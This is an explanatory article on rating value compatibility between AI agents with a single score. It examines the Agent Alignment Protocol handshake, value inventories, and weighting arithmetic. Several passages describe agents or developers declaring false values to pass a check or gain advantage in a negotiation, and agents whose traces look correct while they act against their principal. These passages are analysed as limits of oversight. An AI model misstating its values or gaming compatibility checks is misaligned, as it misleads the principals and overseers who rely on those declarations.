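# Scoring value compatibility between AI agents with a single number

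## What a value compatibility score is and how it is used

A value compatibility score is a single number that rates how well two AI agents can work together, given the priorities each acts on. Before a joint task begins, a developer or the software that connects the agents computes the score and compares it with a threshold. The agents go ahead if the score reaches the threshold; otherwise, they stop or a person reviews the case.

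An agent here is an AI system that pursues tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal, by taking actions such as searching, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A value is a general priority, such as privacy or speed, by which an agent ranks options across many situations. An instruction like "Book the 9.40 train" lapses once the agent has the ticket, whereas a value, such as a steady preference for the booking site that asks for the least personal data, applies to any journey. An agent can have values in this sense whether or not it cares about anything.

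Values can conflict. If the site that asks for the least data is also the slowest, a list containing "privacy" and "speed" does not determine which site the agent picks. Each value also needs a weight, a number for how much it counts against the others. A value profile is a list of values with their weights. The weights usually add up to 1, so a developer who raises one has to lower another. Declared values are those that an agent or its developer states, and they may differ from the values that the agent's conduct shows.

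A value compatibility score becomes relevant when agents from different developers interact, as when a purchasing agent from one company deals with a sales agent from another, or when coding agents with different owners work in one codebase. Each developer then knows only their own side and has to take the other on trust. A single agent doesn't need a score, and neither, usually, do several agents from one team, whose developers wrote all the instructions and can compare them. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic writes that an increase in real-world interaction between agents is imminent, and that its volume could plausibly overtake both interaction among people and interaction between people and agents. These are expectations from a company that sells agents, and Anthropic concedes a lot of uncertainty about what such interaction looks like at scale.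 But one reason for concern applies even at modest volumes, which is that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A person who can vet an agent's few regular partners has no time to vet one that the agent found two seconds ago and will drop in another ten.

Developers could instead test the agents together, but the number of trials grows quickly. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and each pair needs at least one trial, or several if it will take on several kinds of task. Developers who use value profiles write only 100 of them, and a program makes the 4,950 comparisons in moments, though a comparison can be no more reliable than the profiles it uses.

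### Alignment, similarity and compatibility

Discussions of such scores often use "value alignment" for three different relations, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

An agent is aligned with its principal to the extent that it ranks options as the principal would want it to. Similarity is how close two value profiles are to each other, regardless of the principals or the task. Compatibility is how well two agents can work together on a particular task without either defeating what the other values.

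Similarity, alignment and compatibility can each be present without the others. Suppose two developers make the same mistake and build agents that put speed far above privacy, although both principals want the reverse. The agents' profiles are identical, so their similarity is perfect, but neither agent is aligned. They may still be compatible, because they will pass customer records back and forth without friction, though both principals will be worse off for it. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating a price may have identical profiles and each serve its principal faithfully, yet they conflict because any saving for the buyer is a loss for the seller. A translation agent and a payments agent can have quite different profiles and still work well together, because no decision in their joint task depends on the values over which they differ.

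The three relations also differ in what a developer has to know to measure them. To measure alignment, the developer must find out what the principal wants, which is hard even for one's own agent and mostly impossible for a stranger's. Compatibility requires knowing which decisions the agents share in the task and what happens to one agent when the other gets its way. Similarity requires only two profiles and some arithmetic. It is by far the easiest of the three to measure, which tempts developers to compute similarity and label the result "compatibility". In test design, a score's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is named after. A similarity score labeled "compatibility" has construct validity only to the extent that similarity and compatibility go together for the agents and task in question.

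### The Agent Alignment Protocol

Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source package and specification from 2026, already implements a check of this kind. Mnemom says it builds trust infrastructure for AI agents. The project is small, with six stars on GitHub at one count, and is interesting more for its design than its reach.

The protocol is meant to fill a gap in existing standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents negotiate tasks with each other, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) authorises payments. Mnemom argues that none of them addresses whether an agent serves its principal's interests. The protocol has three components. An alignment card records what the developer claims about the agent, and an AP-Trace logs the decisions the agent made. The third, the Value Coherence Handshake, is a check that two agents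 run before they coordinate, and it is the only component that concerns compatibility.

The first step is to create the card, which a developer can do with a single command that takes a few values as plain words, such as "principal_benefit,transparency,harm_prevention", and writes them into a file. The sample card is for an agent that searches for products, compares them and recommends one. Its values section has a "declared" list, containing principal_benefit, transparency and minimal_data, and a "conflicts_with" list, containing deceptive_marketing and hidden_fees. Neither list has weights, so if the agent could be more transparent only by handing over more data, its declared values would not show which of the two it would favour.

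The rest of the sample card is more concrete than its list of values. It identifies the agent and its principal, a human who has delegated authority to it. It lists what the agent may do on its own, forbids it to share credentials or subscribe to services, and requires it to refer any purchase above 100 to someone else. The agent must also keep its traces for 90 days and make them available for queries. The ban on sharing credentials is probably more useful than the word "transparency" to a partner who wants to know what the agent will do, because an outsider can tell when an agent has broken the ban.

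The "conflicts_with" list is the part of the card that most resembles a veto, a rule by which one conflict is enough to reject a partner. The two sample entries are bad business practices rather than priorities that an agent might rank lower. Presumably the check finds a conflict when an entry on one card's list appears among the other card's declared values. But a developer whose agent adds hidden fees has every reason to leave "hidden_fees" off the card, so the check would catch only partners who are candid about an objectionable practice. The list could be more useful for entries that an honest developer might well declare, such as "maximum_speed" or "full_data_sharing", which involve conflicts between legitimate priorities.

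Then the agents exchange alignment cards. A2A already gives each agent a public description with its name, purpose and address, and AAP adds a link to the agent's alignment card. An agent that finds a possible partner through A2A can therefore fetch the partner's card in the same step.

Once it has both cards, one agent's software calls a function named check_coherence. The Python version takes the agent's own card, the other agent's card and a task context. The task context makes this a check of compatibility, at least in form, because without it the function would have only two declarations to compare. However, Mnemom's README does not explain how the task context affects the result, and it lists the command-line version as taking only the two cards.

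The function returns a verdict, compatible or not, along with a score and the conflicts it found. Mnemom's *aip-otel-exporter*, a companion tool, sends the results to monitoring software, where an operator can follow them over time. Its documentation lists five items recorded for each coherence check: whether the agents are compatible, the score, whether to proceed, how many values matched and how many conflicted. "Compatible" and "proceed" are separate fields, so they may be able to differ, though the documentation does not describe a case where they do. The two counts suggest that the check treats each value as either a match or a conflict, and does not measure how much two agents differ on a value they both hold.

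The README, the package page and the exporter's documentation do not explain how the score is calculated from the two cards, and no formula for it was found. They also do not specify whether two matches offset one conflict, whether a conflict determines the verdict regardless of the score, or what happens to a value that appears on only one card. A developer who sees 0.7 cannot tell from these documents what a pair of agents would have to change to reach 0.8.

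Mnemom's sample code bases its decision on the verdict and doesn't use the score. If the agents are compatible, the task proceeds. If they are not, the program prints the conflicts, and a comment in the code suggests either escalating to the principals or negotiating the scope of the task. Escalating means letting the people or organisations behind the agents decide whether to accept the conflict. Negotiating scope means shrinking the joint task until the conflict no longer matters. For example, two agents that clash over hidden fees might still compare prices together and leave the purchase to someone else. Both remedies depend on the list of conflicts, because a principal who sees only "0.41" can't tell that the problem is "hidden_fees". The function reports the conflict, and the developer's own code determines what happens next.

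Mnemom lists five limits in the README and tells readers not to skip them. The package page for a later release of its *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, version 0.4.0, repeats them unchanged. The most important one for a compatibility score is that coherence is relative to declared values. The handshake compares what two cards declare, but it does not verify that the agents hold those values or will act on them. A developer can declare three values by typing three words into the command that creates a card. Two agents could pass the handshake easily just because their developers copied the same sample card.

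The traces partly fill this gap, but the handshake does not use them. A separate function compares a trace with the card of the agent that produced it. It checks, among other things, that the agent stayed within its permitted actions, escalated decisions when it should have, and cited only values it had declared. It also returns a similarity score between 0 and 1, with a warning when the score is low. This score is easy to confuse with the coherence score because the same package produces both. But the coherence score compares two agents' cards, while the similarity score compares an agent's conduct with its own card, so an agent could have a very high similarity score and still be a poor partner for almost any other agent.

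A developer could ask for a partner's traces and run this check before the handshake, which would be better than reading the card alone, but three more of the five limits affect how much it would help. Traces are samples taken at decision points, and significant reasoning may happen between them. A verified trace is consistent with the card, but the card's values may not be good or the outcome beneficial. And an agent can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests. The sample trace illustrates the difficulty. The agent chose between a product with a score of 0.85 and one with a score of 0.72 that was flagged as sponsored content. It picked the first and logged that it had marked the sponsored product down for its principal's benefit. But the first product had the higher score anyway, so an agent that had no objection to sponsored content and just took the top score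 would have made the same choice and could have written the same explanation.

The remaining limit is that the tests so far cover only agents built on transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Other designs may behave in ways the protocol does not capture, but this is a minor restriction for most agents in use today.

Mnemom calls AAP a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol. Its GitHub page less carefully describes the same software as "the missing trust layer for the agent stack". The first description fits the design better. A handshake lets a developer read about a stranger's agent, and it lets an honest developer state a conflict early. It doesn't protect against a developer who fills in the card with whatever will pass.

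### The steps behind any score

However a protocol arrives at its number, someone has to settle five things along the way, whether openly or by default.

Someone must first decide which values the comparison covers, because a value that is not on the list cannot affect the score. AAP lets each developer choose the words for these values, so one card may have "minimal_data" where another has "privacy", and scoring requires a way to tell whether these are the same value. Each value also needs a weight, and a method that simply counts matches gives them all equal weight.

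*Decomposing* a problem of this sort into its parts has a precedent outside software.

The forum post *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* considers two agents, neither of which dominates the other, that have to agree on how to live with each other. It argues that a good first step is for each to share its values with the other. To do this, an agent has to convey its ontology, the set of objects and concepts in terms of which it sees the world, and then the values it assigns to them. The ontology corresponds roughly to the list, and the assigned values to the weights. The list has to come first because two agents cannot usefully compare how much they care about privacy until they mean the same thing by "privacy". The post also supposes that values are probably compact enough to transmit eventually, but a protocol that fits them into a short file relies on a far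 stronger assumption.

Next, the method compares the two agents value by value. The result for each value may be a match or a conflict, as the counts in AAP suggest, or it may be the distance between two weights. The method then combines these results into one number, so quite different patterns of agreement can produce the same score. Many methods use a compensatory rule, such as a simple average, which lets a good result on one value make up for a bad result on another. A veto does not allow this.

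The last step is to apply a threshold, which turns the score into permission or refusal. Each step takes the previous ones as given, so a well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a value that nobody listed, and a better formula cannot correct weights that a developer invented. None of the five steps examines how the agents behave. Because the formula produces a score even when the profiles are false, they have to be checked against the agents' conduct separately.

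### Three agents as a worked example

The following example uses three agents, A, B and C, each from a different developer. Each agent's profile gives weights to the same five values, and the weights add up to 1. The values are speed (finishing sooner), cost (spending less), privacy (exposing less personal data), reversibility (choosing options that someone can later undo) and transparency (letting other people see what the agent did and why).

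| Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Cost | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Privacy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reversibility | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Transparency | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A is the cautious agent. It gives reversibility the most weight, seven times as much as speed, and privacy the second most. B has the same weights as A for cost, privacy and transparency, but a higher weight for speed and a lower one for reversibility. C matches A and B only on transparency, and all its weights fall between A's weights for speed and reversibility.

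A small decision shows how the weights affect an agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to clear out old customer files and can either delete them now or archive them for a month first. Immediate deletion gets 1 point for speed and 0 for reversibility, archiving gets 0 and 1, and the two options tie on the other three values. If an agent multiplies each option's points by its weights and adds up the results, the tied values add the same amount to both totals, so only the weights on speed and reversibility affect the choice. Leaving out the ties, A scores deletion at 0.05 and archiving at 0.35, so it archives. B scores them at 0.25 and 0.15, so it deletes. C scores them at 0.15 and 0.25, so it archives, though by a narrower margin than A.

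The example assumes that all three developers mean the same thing by the five words and that each agent ranks its options exactly as its weights imply. Either assumption may be false for real agents, and a card of the kind that AAP uses guarantees neither.

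## Listing the values to be compared

The three developers in the example share a list of five values, but developers who meet through a protocol usually can't count on sharing one. A developer can write a list freely, adopt someone else's inventory, or derive a list from what agents do.

### Free declaration by the developer

Mnemom's alignment card uses free declaration, in which each developer writes whatever words seem right. This takes almost no effort, and it lets developers name things that no general inventory would contain, such as hidden fees.

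Developers can also declare whole rules instead of single words. The Value Context Protocol (VCP), a format for carrying preferences and rules of behaviour from one AI system to another, uses a document of weighted rules called a "constitution". *Core concepts*, a guide from Creed Space, the organisation behind the protocol, contains a sample rule against recommending anything above the user's budget tier. The rule has a weight of 0.9, applies when the user's budget is limited, and makes an exception for users who explicitly ask for premium options.

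An outsider can easily check such a rule, as with the ban on sharing credentials in Mnemom's sample card. But two constitutions are harder to compare than two lists of words, because developers can protect the same value with rules that share no words. VCP is also at an early stage. Creed Space's *Use and legal notices* (2026) describes the site as an educational demonstration and states that the software packages were released without independent review.

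Agents that freely declare their own values can also misstate them to gain an advantage. Alex Ray's forum post *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* proposes that agents begin by sharing their values. One commenter objects that a dishonest agent can exploit a trusting one by declaring whichever false values would shift the Nash equilibria (the combinations of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone) in its own favour. For example, a buyer's agent in a hurry might declare that speed hardly matters, so that the seller's agent doesn't charge extra for it. The commenter suggests that both sides could commit to their declarations in advance, but concedes that an agent that can predict the other's declaration can still tailor its own.

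### A fixed inventory: Schwartz's theory

With a fixed inventory, developers no longer choose the words. The obvious candidate is the theory of basic human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He wanted a set of values that people in every society recognise, and he derived ten from three universal needs: to meet the body's needs, to coordinate with other people, and to keep a group alive and well. Nine of the ten fall into four groups.

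| Group | Values | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) | Self-enhancement |

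The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz (2022) arranges the values in a circle. An action that serves one value tends to serve its neighbours and work against the values on the far side, so someone who seeks power over others will often act against universalism. He adds that people do pursue opposed values, but in different acts and at different times. The circle shows how close any two values are, while a plain list treats them all as equally different. Tradition and conformity share a wedge, and stimulation lies on the opposite side, so a compatibility score could treat tradition and conformity as a near match and tradition and stimulation as a likely conflict.

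Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division into ten values was arbitrary, because the motivations behind the values form a continuum. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The data supported the distinctions among the 19 and largely supported their predicted order. Researchers can use all 19, or combine neighbouring values into ten, four or two.

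The result of a comparison can depend on how finely the circle is divided. The original "security" value covered both personal safety and the stability of society. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated the two and found that concern for social stability strongly predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not. Similarly, two agents could give "security" the same weight even though one protects its principal's accounts and the other protects the systems everyone uses.

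### Extraction from conduct

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists values drawn from the behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It defines a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a response.

The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai from 18 to 25 February 2025. Many requests, such as asking for the capital of France, leave little room for values, so the researchers used a Claude model to select the conversations that called for judgement, which left 308,210, or 44 percent. They then prompted another Claude model to name the values the assistant had shown, whether stated or implied by its choices, in one to four words each. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match their role and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".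 An algorithm then clustered labels with similar meanings, and the researchers edited the cluster names by hand.

The result was 3,307 distinct AI values, grouped into 266 small clusters, then 26 larger ones, and finally five at the top: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8 percent of the time. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations that called for judgement and transparency in 17.4 percent, but three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time. The full list is too long for a quick check between agents, and almost any two assistants would look alike if compared only on the five top clusters. A developer would have to pick a level in between, much as a user of Schwartz's circle does.

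The list gives some support to Schwartz's inventory, since all of his values seem to have an equivalent in it. But more than half of the values the model recorded were practical or epistemic, and few inventories made for people include entries like "logical coherence". Huang and colleagues also doubt that a language model's score for valuing hedonism would reveal much about how the model behaves. An inventory made for people therefore has several entries that agents hardly need, and few for the priorities that guide most of an assistant's work.

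Extracting values from usage data prevents a developer from improving the list by choosing more flattering words. But it needs a large amount of data, so developers can't use it before release, and they have no such data about a stranger's agent they have just encountered. Claude models labelled Claude's own conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have been predisposed to find helpfulness. The data also come from one company's chat assistant, which mostly gave advice and wrote text, so they are weak evidence about agents that spend money or delete files.

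Values that appear only in rare situations are also hard to list. Claude stated its ethical values most openly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted, and it strongly resisted in only 3.0 percent of conversations. A record of an agent's ordinary work may therefore contain little evidence of its firmest limits.

### The naming problem

Two agents may use the same word for different things, however their developers obtain the words. In the data from Huang and colleagues, "autonomy" could mean a basic right of the individual, a way for a team at work to perform better, or a patient's right to decide within ethical limits. In the worked example, A, B and C all give transparency a weight of 0.20, which would look like perfect agreement even if A's developer meant a full log that A's principal can read and B's meant telling the other agent everything relevant to the task. In a joint negotiation,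 B could then reveal a price limit that A's principal wanted to keep private, while acting on a value the two supposedly share.

The opposite error occurs when two developers use different words for the same value, such as "reversibility" and "recoverability". A program that compares words then finds no match, even though the agents agree. This error is usually less harmful than a false match because it lowers the score, so a person may review the pair and notice the mistake. A false match raises the score, which gives nobody a reason to check.

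Ray divides the task into transmitting concepts and then assigning value to them. A difference in what "transparency" means has to be fixed in the first step, because adjusting the weights can't remove it. Agents could transmit a concept through cases. Before exchanging any weights, both could classify the same 20 sample actions, such as sending a customer's postcode to a delivery firm, as respecting or violating privacy. If they disagree on six, they have different concepts of privacy to sort out first. A score that compares words needs shared concepts, although cooperation in general doesn't. Many organisms live together without any, as noted in a reply to *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*.

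VCP's tools take a shortcut by translating every developer's principles into Schwartz's vocabulary. Creed Space's *vcp-sdk*, an older Python package for the protocol, has a command that maps a written principle, such as "Never endanger a child", to a Schwartz value. A related tool, which AI systems can call directly, also flags tensions between values on Schwartz's circle. A constitution with one principle under tradition and another under stimulation would presumably trigger a warning, even if the two principles never applied to the same decision.

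Creed Space does not explain on the package page how the tool picks a value. Its server makes no network calls and the package is only about 90 kB, so the tool probably relies on keywords or simple rules rather than a language model. Picking one value is hard with any method, because a rule like "Never endanger a child" could fall under security, benevolence or universalism, and a tool that returns one value has to drop the others. The protocol lets publishers sign a constitution, but Creed Space says the basic signature proves the constitution's origin and integrity, not its meaning.

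Translation can also merge values that matter separately. Schwartz's inventory has no entry for privacy or reversibility, and a classifier could reasonably put both under security. B would then have 0.40 on security (0.25 for privacy plus 0.15 for reversibility), and so would C (0.15 plus 0.25). Suppose they have to decide whether to keep a recoverable copy of a customer's records, and the options differ only on privacy and reversibility. B puts privacy first and destroys the copy, while C puts reversibility first and keeps it. Yet their translated profiles are identical on security, the one value meant to cover this decision.

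### What a good list requires

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose when several things matter at once, has standards for such lists. The usual reference is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A list should cover everything important to the decision, without duplicates or irrelevant items.

An incomplete list of values hides conflicts. A and B differ only on speed and reversibility. If the list included only cost, privacy and transparency, both agents would have 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20 and look identical. They would still disagree about whether to delete the old customer files, because that choice depends entirely on the two missing values.

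Listing the same value twice under different names can raise or lower the score. Suppose the score is the share of listed values on which two agents agree, and they agree on four of five but conflict on reversibility. The score is 4/5, or 0.80. Adding "recoverability" as a separate entry counts the same conflict twice and lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67. Adding "data minimisation" instead, when the list already includes privacy and the agents agree on it, raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83.

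A less obvious duplicate arises when a list contains both an end and a means to it. If a developer wants transparency only because a readable log makes mistakes easier to undo, transparency partly repeats reversibility. Such a duplicate can distort a score, and it can do more harm if an agent pursues the list as its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which an agent can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state. If the reward function gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward can stay there indefinitely. Reaching the goal would earn a large reward once, but would commit the agent to a very long stretch in a state that earns little.

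Irrelevant values inflate agreement, and a developer can add them without lying. The same two agents have four matches and one conflict, for a score of 4/5 = 0.80. Suppose the list also included five values that neither developer contests, such as helpfulness, professionalism, clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which are all among the ten most common in the Claude data. The score would rise to 9/10 = 0.90, with the conflict unchanged. The agents would then meet a threshold of 0.85 that they failed with the shorter list. With 100 values and the same one conflict, the score would be 0.99.

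Weighting the values does not prevent this padding. If A and B each moved half of its total weight to the five new values, in the same proportions, every difference between them would halve, so the gap on speed would shrink from 0.20 to 0.10. But A would still archive the old files and B would still delete them, because neither would have changed how it ranks speed against reversibility.

A fixed inventory stops developers from adding entries, but it may already contain irrelevant ones. Two agents that schedule deliveries have no use for hedonism, tradition or stimulation, yet a method that counts shared indifference as agreement records three matches. A better safeguard is to start from the decisions the agents will share and keep only the values on which the available options differ. For the old customer files, those values are speed and reversibility. However, someone has to redo the list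 for each kind of task, which offsets part of the saving in effort that made profiles attractive.

### What silence about a value can mean

When a value appears on one card but not the other, the method needs a way to interpret the gap. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who design AI objectives with people who draft contracts, since neither can fully put what they intend into explicit terms. Economists attribute gaps in contracts to drafting errors, terms that would be hard to enforce, and the effort of thinking everything through. A developer's card may omit a value for the same reasons, or because the developer doesn't care about it, considers it too obvious to mention, or would rather not reveal a conflict.

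Suppose that A's developer lists five values. The other card matches on three, conflicts on one and does not mention reversibility. A method that counts matches can then produce any of these scores:

| Reading of the silence | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent gives reversibility no weight | Count a conflict | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The other developer takes reversibility for granted | Count a match | 4/5 = 0.80 |
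| The other agent's view is unknown | Leave the value out | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Leaving the value out assumes that the agents agree about reversibility as often as they do about everything else. If the view is unknown, an honest scorer would report a range from 0.60 to 0.80 and ask the other developer. Another reason to ask is a suspicion that the developer left the value out on purpose, which no number in the table reflects.

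How the method treats unmentioned values also affects what developers write. If silence counts as a match, an empty card gets a perfect score. If the method leaves out unmentioned values, a card that lists only one safe value can score 1/1. Counting silence as a conflict gives developers a reason to address every value, though not necessarily honestly.

### When an agent optimises an incomplete list

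Leaving a value off the list can make a comparison misleading. It can also do direct damage when an agent treats the list as its objective and optimizes for it as far as possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The person gives a robot (their word for any AI agent) an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then maximizes that objective within the resource limits. It has no reason to protect the attributes that the person left out, though it doesn't aim to harm them.

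The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute it does count, and so improve its objective. That contradicts the assumption that the state was final.

The result can still be acceptable if the lowest possible value isn't very low. The second theorem covers the worse case, and it has two conditions. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of the others. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully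 optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of welfare, however low. This holds for every choice of the J attributes and every method of optimising them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, maximizing it gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, the designer gains at first but ends up worse off than at the start. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

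The theorems do not apply to a comparison that a developer runs once and then sets aside, because nobody is optimising anything. They become relevant when developers tune their agents to raise the score, or when one agent acts on a list that omits something its partner values. If B's list had no entry for reversibility, B would have no reason to stop sacrificing it for speed in a joint task with A, and A's principal would bear the loss.

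Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing several of the model's assumptions improves the outcome. The person gains if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it. The person can also gain by regularly revising the objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than the person can react. If the person uses both remedies and chooses suitable attributes at each step, the process converges on the best possible state. A developer could apply the first remedy by instructing an agent to leave alone anything that its list of values omits. But the agent would need to recognise those things without a list of them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do robustly.

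## Weighting the values

Two developers who agree on a list of values still have to decide how much each one counts relative to the others. A's profile gives reversibility a weight of 0.35 and speed a weight of 0.05. Most readers will take this to mean that A finds reversibility seven times as important as speed, which isn't precise enough to settle a choice because it doesn't specify how much speed A would give up for a given gain in reversibility.

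### A weight as a rate of exchange

In the decision about old customer files, deletion scored 1 for speed, the best result available, and archiving scored 0, the worst. A's weight of 0.05 on speed is therefore the gain, by A's own values, from moving speed from its worst level to its best, and its weight of 0.35 on reversibility is the gain from the same move on that value. The ratio of the two weights gives the rate at which A would trade one value for the other. A would accept the worst speed instead of the best in return for any gain of more than a seventh of a point on reversibility. If the range between the worst and best results changes, the correct weights change too, even if the principal's preferences stay the same.

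Suppose a principal would pay £10 to save an hour. In one job, the options take between 1 and 11 hours and cost between £0 and £100. Going from the slowest option to the fastest saves 10 hours, worth £100, and going from the most expensive to the cheapest also saves £100, so speed and cost each get a weight of 0.50. In a second job, the range of costs is the same, but the options take between 1 and 3 hours. Going from the slowest to the fastest now saves only 2 hours, worth £20, so the correct weights are 20/120 = 0.17 for speed and 100/120 = 0.83 for cost.

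An agent that carries the old weights into the second job can choose badly:

| | Fast option (1 hour, £60) | Slow option (3 hours, £10) |
|---|---|---|
| Points for speed | 1 | 0 |
| Points for cost | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with the old weights (0.50, 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Total with the correct weights (0.17, 0.83) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With the old weights, the agent picks the fast option and spends an extra £50 to save two hours that its principal values at £20.

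This mistake is common among professional analysts. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing about comparing system designs, note that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights by importance alone and ignore the range. Even people who know that a range has changed often adjust their weights too little.

Swing weighting avoids the mistake by having the developer imagine every value at its worst level and judge how much each "swing" from worst to best would matter. In one version, offered by the decision-analysis program Web-HIPRE, the developer gives 10 points to the swing that matters least, gives the others proportionally more, and then divides each score by the total. A's developer might give 10 points to speed, 30 to cost, 40 to transparency, 50 to privacy and 70 to reversibility. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives A's profile exactly.

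The profiles of A, B and C don't include ranges, as most published profiles probably wouldn't, so they are less informative than they look. B gives speed a weight of 0.25 and cost a weight of 0.15. If its developer had ranges of 10 hours and £100 in mind, an hour is worth 0.025 and a pound 0.0015, so B will pay about £17 to save an hour. If the developer had 2 hours in mind and the same £100, B will pay about £83. Two developers could therefore publish identical profiles for agents that differ fivefold in how much they will pay to save an hour.

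### Which arithmetic the numbers allow

Numbers that represent preferences can carry different amounts of information, and their scale determines how they can be used.

| Scale | Information in the numbers | Example | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Ranks, star ratings | Comparing, counting, taking a median |
| Interval | Order and size of gaps, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Celsius | Also averaging and comparing differences |
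| Ratio | All of this, with a true zero | Hours, pounds | Also forming ratios, such as "twice as long" |

A conclusion calculated from ratings should still hold when the scale is relabelled in a way that keeps all its information. Suppose a reviewer rates two possible partners on two values, from 1 to 5. The first gets 3 and 3, and the second gets 1 and 4, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the ratings are only ordinal, they show the order of the levels and not the distance between them, so the reviewer could as well have numbered the five levels 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The second partner then averages 4.5 and ranks first. The reviewer's opinions are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes only from the choice of labels.

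Ranks lose even more information. Agent A ranks its values in the order reversibility, privacy, transparency, cost, speed. An agent with weights of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 on the same values has the same ranking, but it can choose differently. Suppose that archiving the old files gets only 0.8 points for reversibility, because some of the archive will be unreadable. Agent A scores archiving at 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 and deletion at 0.05, so it archives. The other agent scores archiving at 0.22 × 0.8 = 0.176 and deletion at 0.18, so it deletes.

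A weighted total needs each value to be scored on at least an interval scale. A weight of zero then means that the value doesn't count at all, and ratios between weights are meaningful as long as each weight is tied to the units behind the scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. Efficiency scores reflect travel time, and sustainability scores reflect fuel use. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the traveller takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value with the larger weight. If the times were in hours, restating them in minutes without changing the weights would make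 the totals −218 and −253.2, and the traveller would take the city route.

### When weights can represent preferences

Even with the right ranges and scales, a set of weights can describe an agent only if its preferences meet certain conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Preferential independence is harder to meet. It requires that the way the agent trades some values against each other not depend on the levels of the remaining values. A standard theorem, covered in Keeney and Raiffa's textbook, applies to outcomes without risk. If at least three values matter and preferences change smoothly, an additive formula can represent the preferences if and only if every group of values is preferentially independent of the rest. If only two values matter, a further condition is required.

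Real priorities can easily fail this test. For example, a payments agent might have to choose between acting fast without keeping a log and acting slowly with one. It prefers speed when the bank can reverse the payment, since someone can correct an error later, but prefers the log when the payment is final. An additive formula would need speed to outweigh transparency in the first case and the reverse in the second, which no single pair of weights allows. The agent is consistent, but its profile needs separate weights for reversible and final payments.

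When outcomes are uncertain, adding up points requires a stricter condition. An agent that chooses between gambles by their expected total points must care only about the probabilities of outcomes on each value separately, not about whether a privacy breach and an irreversible error tend to occur together. A cautious principal may well care about that, because they can tolerate either failure alone but perhaps not both at once.

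### Equal weights, self-ratings and rankings

The easiest way to set weights is to make them equal. This may be reasonable for a developer who knows nothing about an agent's priorities, but in the example it gives each of the five values a weight of 0.20, which makes A, B and C indistinguishable. Equal weighting also isn't neutral, because it treats every swing from worst to best as equally important, whatever the ranges are.

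With self-ratings, the developer or the agent rates each value, say from 1 to 10, and divides each rating by the total. Every value can be rated high, because giving privacy a 10 doesn't require giving speed less. Ratings of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 9 become weights between 0.18 and 0.22, which are nearly equal.

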